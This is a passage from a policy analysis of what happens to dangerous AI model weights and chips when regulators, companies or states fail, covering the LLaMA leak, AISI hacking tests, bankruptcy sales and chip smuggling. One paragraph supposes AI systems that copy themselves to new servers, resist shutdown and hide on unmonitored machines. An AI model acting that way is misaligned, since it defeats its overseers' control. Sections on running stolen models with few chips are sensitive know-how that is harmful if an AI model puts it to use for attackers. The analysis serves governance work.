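| Reversible | Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; deterrence and enforcement are weak |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. He rates weak enforcement as reversible and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. After a collapse, a new government could rebuild its inspectorate within a few years, but it could not recall any models that had leaked in the meantime.

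In this analysis, a "catastrophically dangerous" model is one that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help somebody cause one, or be modified to do either. A model might therefore meet the definition long before it appears dangerous.

A frightened government or company might decide to delete such a model. Deletion is easy, but Barnett explains that nobody can yet prove to others that every copy is gone. A developer could keep tamper-proof logs of the whole training process, but an attacker can sometimes extract data by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the logs would not record. The developer might also secretly keep a copy, which would be much easier than for an outsider to take one. Inspectors who arrived after training couldn't rule out that someone had already copied the model elsewhere. Barnett concludes that even a developer who had deleted a dangerous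 model would have to remain under surveillance.

Because weights can be copied, some of the remedies that worked for weapons would not work for them. When American soldiers in Iraq paid $250 for a missile, they took it off the market, but someone who sold back stolen weights could keep a copy and sell it again. Project Sapphire flew uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee, but doing the same with a drive of stolen weights would not rule out copies on other drives.

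Weights might also spread without being stolen. Barnett considers future AI systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers, and adapt when people tried to shut them down. He cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics or trying to shut down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough. Such systems may not exist yet. If one did escape, it would presumably last longest on servers that nobody was monitoring.

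### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known leak of a model happened without the collapse of any regulator or state. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began sharing them through a peer-to-peer network, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes it on.

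Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on private computers. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a team at Stanford University had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anybody to download.

The leak probably came from somebody with legitimate access, while Meta was solvent and the courts were open. It fits the arithmetic above, since Meta had sent the file to many people and needed all of them to keep it private. The leak did little visible harm, and free models overtook LLaMA long ago. In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of any openly released model, but they warned in *Beyond the Binary* that this was not evidence of safety.

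A licence can do little once model weights have been released. Chinese military users allegedly adapted Meta's open models even though the terms prohibited it. A licence is an active safeguard, because somebody has to discover the breach and take the offender to court.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Many models, including LLaMA's successors, are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. A thief gains most from stealing a closed model when the best open models are far behind it.

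The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for two Chinese models. The stronger, GLM-5.2, had come out in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on.

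Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models lag by an average of four months in general ability. In October its researchers looked at hacking alone, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap. The newest measurement, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates from 8 December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released in June.

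| Source | Period or date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking, on three new networks | 4 to 5 months |

When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). At that point a stolen American model would have been worth far more to a criminal than any free model. By November an open model had caught up with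 the closed models of June, but the closed models had also improved.

Attackers already use open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks with AI agents had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

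The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were easy to detect, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring only if someone is there to detect the attacks and follow the practice. A ministry whose technicians left six months ago has no one to do either, so the same cheap open models would be considerably more dangerous to it.

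### What a stolen frontier model could do

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. AISI and a security firm had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks deliberately included a weak path for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one did not, and that two OpenAI models still broke in without human help.

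Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

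AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes important limits to the test: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to expect a member of the public to break into a bank with GPT-6.2 Astra. The first two are much less reassuring about a stolen copy. A thief would run the model beyond the reach of OpenAI's monitoring and could try to remove whatever restraint training had given it, and a target in a collapsed state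 might well have no security team. The head start weakens the evidence either way, because it leaves open how often the models would have got in without it.

Such a model could also help its new owner steal other models. Mali's rebels used Libyan guns to capture army depots, then fought with the weapons they found there. A group with a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra might similarly use it to steal models from a smaller AI company with ordinary defences. Nobody has documented a case of this, but the test suggests that the model could do it.

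### How long a stolen model stays dangerous

Some people would argue that this section overstates the importance of theft. If open models trail frontier models by four to seven months, stealing a frontier model gives the thief only that much of a lead. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the gap holds, an open model should match it between March and June 2027. After that, the stolen model would offer no advantage over one that anybody can download. Stolen uranium stays useful to a bomb-maker for years, but a model stolen in 2020 would have little practical value today.

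This is a strong argument about how much one leak adds, and I would accept most of it for hacking.

It has two weak points. First, it depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. If governments restricted open releases because the models had become too dangerous, no free equivalent would appear, and a stolen copy would keep its value for much longer.

A stolen model becomes outdated only relative to newer models and better defences, because the file can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw exploited by an attack tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency. The hackers published the tool in April, and attackers used it in May and June to cause billions of dollars of damage, largely on computers whose owners had not installed the fix. An old model would similarly be useful against networks that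 nobody had updated, which would be common in a collapsed state.

A model of this size also needs a cluster of chips and people who can set it up, and a militia may have neither. This would probably stop most looters, much as the shortage of gripstocks stopped many Libyan fighters from using their missiles. It is less of an obstacle for an intelligence agency, or for a criminal group that hires one of the engineers who used to run the model. Once the model is running, its user may need little expertise, since GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy with no human help.

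Falling costs reduce this obstacle over time. AISI compared the cost of completing hacking tasks that two models could both solve every time. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which include any profit the companies take, so the difference in computing cost may be smaller.

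Training is also getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Barnett gives estimates that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Most of these savings apply only to new models. A stolen model gets cheaper to run only as chips get cheaper and the software for running it improves. By the time a small gang could afford to run a model stolen in 2026, it could probably download a better one. Falling costs are therefore a stronger reason to worry about old models in general than about stolen ones. The exception is a stolen model with a dangerous ability that no open developer has matched or been willing to publish. Each fall in chip prices would then let more people afford to run the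 stolen copy, and nobody could withdraw it.

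## When a regulator or an AI company fails but the state survives

In September 1987, two men in the Brazilian city of Goiânia went into a derelict clinic and took apart a machine containing 93 grams of radioactive caesium chloride. Four people died, even though Brazil had a working government, a nuclear regulator and a licence on file for the machine.

### How Goiânia lost track of a radiation source

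The clinic had belonged to a partnership of doctors who used the caesium machine to treat cancer. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the licence made a physicist and one of the doctors jointly responsible for the machine and required them to report any significant change to Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission. Around the end of 1985 the practice moved, taking its cobalt machine but leaving the caesium one behind amid a dispute over who owned the old clinic's contents. The commission never received notice of the change. Demolition crews then knocked down most of the building but left the treatment rooms standing.

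The machine stood unguarded for about 21 months. Inspectors might have found it, but the commission only issued the licences. A 1976 decree had made the health departments of Brazil's states responsible for inspecting medical sites, and the IAEA found that some did this job better than others.

- **13 September 1987:** The two men, who had heard rumours of valuable equipment, got the part holding the caesium out with simple tools and took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were vomiting that day. A doctor later told one of them that he had eaten something bad.
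- **18 September:** One of the men pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, thought the powder might be gunpowder and tried to light it. They sold the pieces to a junkyard, whose manager noticed a blue glow that night and took the capsule indoors.
- **21 to 24 September:** Friends and relatives took home fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter, and a six-year-old girl handled it while eating.
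- **28 September:** The manager's wife decided that the powder was making her family ill. She and one of her husband's employees took what was left to the public health department by bus, and the bag burned the employee's shoulder as he carried it.
- **29 September:** A visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium prospecting office. It went off the scale so far from the building that he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

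The manager's wife and the girl were among the dead. Another 28 people had radiation burns, and doctors found contamination on or inside 249 of the roughly 112,000 people they checked. Workers demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

Once officials understood the danger, they identified and closed off the worst areas within a day, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*. So the surviving state did little to prevent the accident but did much to limit the harm. The IAEA calls a 1983 accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, "strikingly similar", so the case was not a one-off.

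The IAEA's main conclusion is that nothing can reduce the responsibility of the person licensed to hold a radioactive source. That is fair as a judgement about blame, but the two licence holders were responsible throughout those 21 months and the source was still left unguarded.

AI weights could be orphaned in much the same way, but they would be harder to recover. The caesium made people ill within hours, and the physicist could trace the contamination from house to house. Copied weights cause no symptoms that would alert anyone, and even a quick response cannot retrieve them.

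### What bankruptcy does with model weights

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property goes into an "estate" used to pay its creditors. The estate includes nearly every legal or financial interest the company had on the day it filed, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). In a liquidation, a trustee must collect the property and turn it into money as quickly as the interests of those with a claim allow. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, the company's managers usually stay on and take over most of a trustee's duties. Trustees and managers must obey the law, but they work for the creditors and are not appointed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

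Weights count as an asset like any other. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues discuss companies that have adapted somebody else's model and companies that only rent access to one. In both cases the original developer may be able to block a transfer, because courts generally hold that a non-exclusive licence cannot pass to a new owner without the licensor's consent. They deliberately leave out companies that both build a model and provide it to others. The leading developers do both, so they have no licensor who could object to a transfer.

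Creditors do have one good reason to keep the weights safe. A secret model is worth much more at auction than one that anybody can download, so creditors should be willing to pay for security until the sale. But if a model is old and no bidder wants it, the estate would have little reason to pay for its storage or to find out which rented servers still held copies.

A bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is a burden or worth very little. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). A waste-oil company had gone bankrupt, and its trustee abandoned a site in New York full of toxic oil, dismissing the 24-hour guards and shutting down the fire suppression system. The court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified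 hazards. The ruling could stop a trustee from abandoning dangerous model weights, but only if a legislature has already passed a law that identifies the hazard.

The weights might also stay in use if the company keeps operating under Chapter 11 or a buyer takes over the service. This is probably the safest outcome, because revenue continues and some engineers stay. But a company short of money may cut its security staff before it cuts anything customers would notice.

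### The sale of Character.AI

In June 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis could find virtually no AI bankruptcies to guide the courts. On 12 October that year, Character.AI, which ran a platform of chatbots that play characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. According to McKim (2026) in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, Google had already hired away the company's founders and licensed its technology. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to "sell, license or dispose of" substantially everything it owned.

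The opening bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old when Character.AI named it as the bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

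On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder. Its bid, worth over $32 million, covered the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for other assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the deals.

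State governments fought the sale, but over users' privacy. Their attorneys general said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors' accounts. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the data. The draft contract contained none of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

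Nobody had much reason to object to the sale of the models themselves, since Character.AI was not a leading developer. The timetable is more worrying, because the company went from filing to a winning bidder in 51 days. If the models had been dangerous, somebody would have had to test them, identify the real buyer and persuade a judge in that time. A leading developer's bankruptcy would draw far more attention, and the federal government would probably step in early, but only if officials understood what was for sale.

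The Disney deal also points to the risk that licensing will spread a model's weights. A trustee can license the same file to as many buyers as will pay, which may well raise more for creditors than a single sale, but every licence that includes the weights creates another holder who might leak them.

### Rules that could stop a dangerous sale

Several existing rules could block a sale of dangerous weights, and all of them need somebody to act.

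| Rule | Who must act | How a sale could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval of the sale | A judge, usually after somebody objects | Nobody tells the judge that the model is dangerous |
| Foreign investment review | A committee led by the Treasury, and the president for a formal ban | The buyer is American, or a shell company hides a foreign owner |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department and prosecutors | The rules do not list the weights, or the buyer keeps them in the country |
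| Consent of a licensor | The developer of the original model | The bankrupt company owns the model outright |
| State safety laws | A state attorney general | The buyer is too small for the law to cover |

Foreign investment review mainly covers purchases of American businesses, so a foreign company that took only a licence to the weights might fall outside it. Export controls fit that case better. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Other export rules still restrict dealings with sanctioned countries and listed companies.

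Size thresholds create a less obvious gap. A 2025 California law requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, to publish how they secure unreleased weights. A bankrupt developer could drop below that line while still holding every model it ever trained. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. They have good arguments that this would stay useful longer than a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. But a company in liquidation spends almost nothing on research, and a shell company set up to buy its models may never have spent anything. Either kind of law could close the gap by also covering anyone who holds the weights of a developer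 it once covered.

### Planning for custody

The sums involved are much larger for Anthropic than in the Character.AI case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's filings for its stock market listing disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease goods and services, against revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that the company had returned to an operating loss.

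These figures suggest that if a developer of this kind failed, its biggest creditors would probably be suppliers of chips and data centres. The weights might be one of the few assets valuable enough to make a difference to them. The figures are not a forecast of failure, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or open to termination, and that some payments run to 2045.

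In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise was about not deleting old models and doesn't cover who would hold the weights if the company ceased to exist. Neither Morgan Lewis nor Chafetz and colleagues discuss who should guard weights during a bankruptcy.

Other industries have to plan for this. Owners of American nuclear reactors must provide for the cost of dismantling them, and large banks must give regulators a plan for their own orderly failure. A plan for model weights would need an up-to-date list of copies and a custodian who had agreed in advance to take or destroy them. It would also need money in a separate trust, because in bankruptcy the custodian would have to compete with creditors for anything left in the company's ordinary accounts.

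### Weakened regulators and absent ones

A regulator can lose its budget, staff, legal powers or independence and still exist. There were examples of most of these in 2025:

- In January President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order under which developers of the largest models had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.
- In the same month the British government replaced the chair of its competition regulator with a former head of Amazon's UK business, while pressing regulators to do more for economic growth.
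- In February the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.
- Over the year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American networks, lost about a third of its staff.
- In December Trump signed an order aimed at overriding certain state AI laws, which Chafetz and colleagues expect opponents to contest.

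These are all cases of weakening rather than collapse, and some are ordinary politics. The American government's AI testing body got a new name and a narrower brief in June 2025, but a year later it was still testing Chinese models alongside its British counterpart. Europe was adding rules, and its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But American regulators had little expertise to lose. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that summer of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" on frontier AI.

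A weakened institution is harder to notice than a collapsed one. Everyone in Mosul could see that the soldiers had gone, but in Goiânia the licence was still on file and inspections were still legally required. People may not check for themselves if they believe somebody else is checking.

If a regulator did stop working altogether, the effect would depend on how the law was written. If companies needed permission before acting, as with an export licence, nobody could grant it and lawful exports would stop, but companies allowed to act unless the regulator objected could go ahead. Congress has dealt with one version of this problem by pausing the deadlines for foreign investment reviews when the government has no funding. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, which would have covered most of the Character.AI sale.

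### What could replace a regulator

Courts would still be open, and a judge can do a lot when somebody brings a case, as the order to name Octave Advisors showed. But judges do not search for unsafe models themselves, and a lawsuit over a catastrophe starts only after the catastrophe has happened.

The threat of being sued should make companies more careful, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Once it is bankrupt, further harm costs it nothing extra, and the victims bear the rest. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the possible damage from AI with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

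Friedman proposes that the other AI companies pay whatever the company at fault cannot, in proportion to how risky each of them is. The proposal is modeled on the American system in which insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. It would give companies a reason to watch one another, and they know more about the technology than any regulator. One objection is that a company might take more risks if its rivals shared the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money.

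He concedes that if a company has to fail first, its staff and assets might end up with "even less scrupulous or adversarial actors", including foreign competitors, so it might be safer to keep it afloat. This is the custody problem again, and shared liability would only partly solve it. Rivals would have a strong reason to pay for guarding a failed company's weights only if they remained liable for harm those weights caused after the sale. The scheme would also be weakest in a general crash, when many AI companies were short of money at once.

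Insurers can act as a kind of private inspector by demanding audits and better security as a condition of cover. Friedman says commercial insurance against AI catastrophes may become available. He suggests that AI companies could also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices. But a failing company may stop paying its premiums, which would normally end its cover.

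Contracts with customers have a similar weakness. A bank or a government department can insist on security standards when it signs up for an AI service. But if the AI company goes bankrupt, it can reject burdensome contracts, and the customer usually gets a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. Users have even less power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes.

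Foreign regulators can fine a developer or shut it out of their markets, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep selling there. A bankrupt company has no sales to protect and may never pay the fine. Foreign regulators also need American help to inspect servers in the United States, as an official in Brussels would for a server in Virginia.

The remaining safeguard is people who notice something wrong and report it. California's 2025 law protects employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, and engineers laid off in a bankruptcy might know which servers nobody was watching, but they would still need somebody to tell. In Goiânia, the manager's wife and the employee brought the evidence to a government office, where it sat on a chair in the courtyard for a day. When the physicist went to the state health department the next afternoon with measurements, officials did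 not believe him at first, and he had to persuade them to let him see the person in charge.

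## What would happen to AI chips and data centres

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it, and in a collapsed state the nearest chips may be in an unguarded data centre. A new government or a large militia might want the whole site working, to train models or sell computing power. Most looters would want servers they could sell. A group that already had a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Keeping a data centre going is by far the hardest of these aims. Running a single model takes less equipment than one might expect from the size of the industry.

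### What a data centre needs every day

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. A standard server with eight of its H100 chips draws about ten kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of these chips needs about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which pumps and fans have to remove continuously.

Diesel generators can cover a power cut, but they burn about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 100,000-chip site would use 900,000 litres a day, or about thirty tanker loads, while one eight-chip server would use about 70 litres.

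A typical site can go much longer without some things than without others. These figures are rough and vary with the site's design.

| What the site needs | How long it can do without | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | The chips slow down, then switch themselves off |
| Electricity from the grid | Minutes on batteries, then a day or several on generators | Everything stops when the fuel runs out |
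| Skilled staff | Days to weeks | Faults build up that nobody can diagnose |
| Spare parts | Weeks to months | Servers drop out one at a time |
| Software updates | Months to years | The site works but gets easier to break into |
| Network connection | Indefinitely, for work inside the building | Outside customers lose access |

If the government collapsed, electricity would probably fail first, because the grid needs fuel, engineers and paying customers. If a foreign supplier withdrew from a country that still worked, the power would stay on and the shortage of parts would be the main problem, unless the equipment needed a remote licence to run.

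In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit several data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage. Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain operation was effectively offline, and *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) adds that several sites there would not restart.

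AWS had $42.2 billion in revenue that spring quarter, plenty of engineers and governments that wanted it back online, so a militia would presumably do worse at repairs. But drones caused this damage, which makes the case better evidence about repair than about neglect. AWS was also talking about data and services, and a building that can't serve customers may still hold thousands of working chips.

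In February 2024 the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in Sudan, reportedly seized telephone companies' data centres in Khartoum and shut down most of the country's networks to make the companies restore service in Darfur. The companies reconnected some customers by setting up again in Port Sudan. The Khartoum sites handled phone traffic and had no large stock of AI chips, but their seizure suggests that an armed group can shut down a data centre just by controlling the building, though it would need the engineers to run it.

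A successor state that took over the grid and kept paying the same engineers could probably keep an undamaged site running until parts ran short.

### How many chips a model needs

Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the range Barnett cites, because they must process trillions of words within a few months. The chips have to share the work and constantly exchange results over a very fast network. Running the model requires only enough memory to hold it and enough speed to respond in the time the user is willing to wait.

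Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) needs at least eight chips, which is one standard server. Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, needs ten and therefore a second server. Four newer chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold the one-terabyte model.

Holding the weights leaves 128 of the server's 1,128 gigabytes free, and practical use soon fills that. A model keeps a record of the text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to process it all again for every new word. The record grows with each token, meaning a word or part of a word. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, it holds two sets of 1,024 numbers for each of 126 layers, at two bytes per number:

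2 × 1,024 × 126 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token.

The record of a task of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 66 gigabytes. The free memory would hold only one such record, and the software that runs the model also needs some of that space. Running ten copies of the model to attack ten networks at once would require several servers. Newer designs need much less memory per token (DeepSeek's V3 needs about a seventh as much), so this limit is loosening.

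The model needs at least eight AI chips to run at a good speed, but a patient user can run it without any. In January 2025 an engineer ran DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a $6,000 computer with a lot of ordinary memory and no AI chips. It produced six to eight tokens a second, which is roughly reading speed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed open models on consumer machines, where no cloud company can monitor them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into AISI's test network. The same attack would take about six days on equipment ten times slower, a delay many attackers could accept.

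### Who would buy looted chips

An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few people can load one into a pick-up truck. The chips plug into a special board, and a looter who took the chips without it could not easily use them. Nvidia's newer systems are harder to steal. One common model puts 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws more than 100 kilowatts.

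The closest evidence of where stolen chips would go comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but said the number could have been as low as 10,000.

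Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a larger total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Smuggling supplied about a quarter of that total.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's researchers added up the public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them because most are unproven. They then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave 530,000. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, gave 700,000. The two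 agree fairly well but are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both.

Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Another, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but is vaguer about the rest.

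The other company is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may have been in transit or in storage, and nobody has proved that the company smuggled any.

Smugglers usually use false paperwork and middlemen. Gomes notes that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that used falsified shipping documents to export at least $160 million worth of chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, with the purchases hidden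 inside larger contracts.

Such records capture very little of the trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way. But even the 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven eight-chip servers, which is plenty to run a leading model, though far too few to train one.

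Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them. Looters in other countries would therefore have buyers with far more money than a local militia has. Most looted chips would probably be sold abroad and used for ordinary commercial work, but one unsold server would be enough to run a stolen model.

### The American rules in December 2026

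The United States tightened its chip export controls on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve companies based in embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

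"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or at several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. This makes sense as a limit on training, but a customer could rent enough H100s to run more than 40 copies of a one-terabyte model without reaching it. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 13 of them, or two servers in practice. The same rule formally abolished the unenforced 2025 controls on exporting model weights.

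On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such admission. Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia stopped selling to one customer, Megaspeed, after Nvidia's staff came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes.

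The Justice Department is still investigating, and two bills that would add export controls have support from both parties. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

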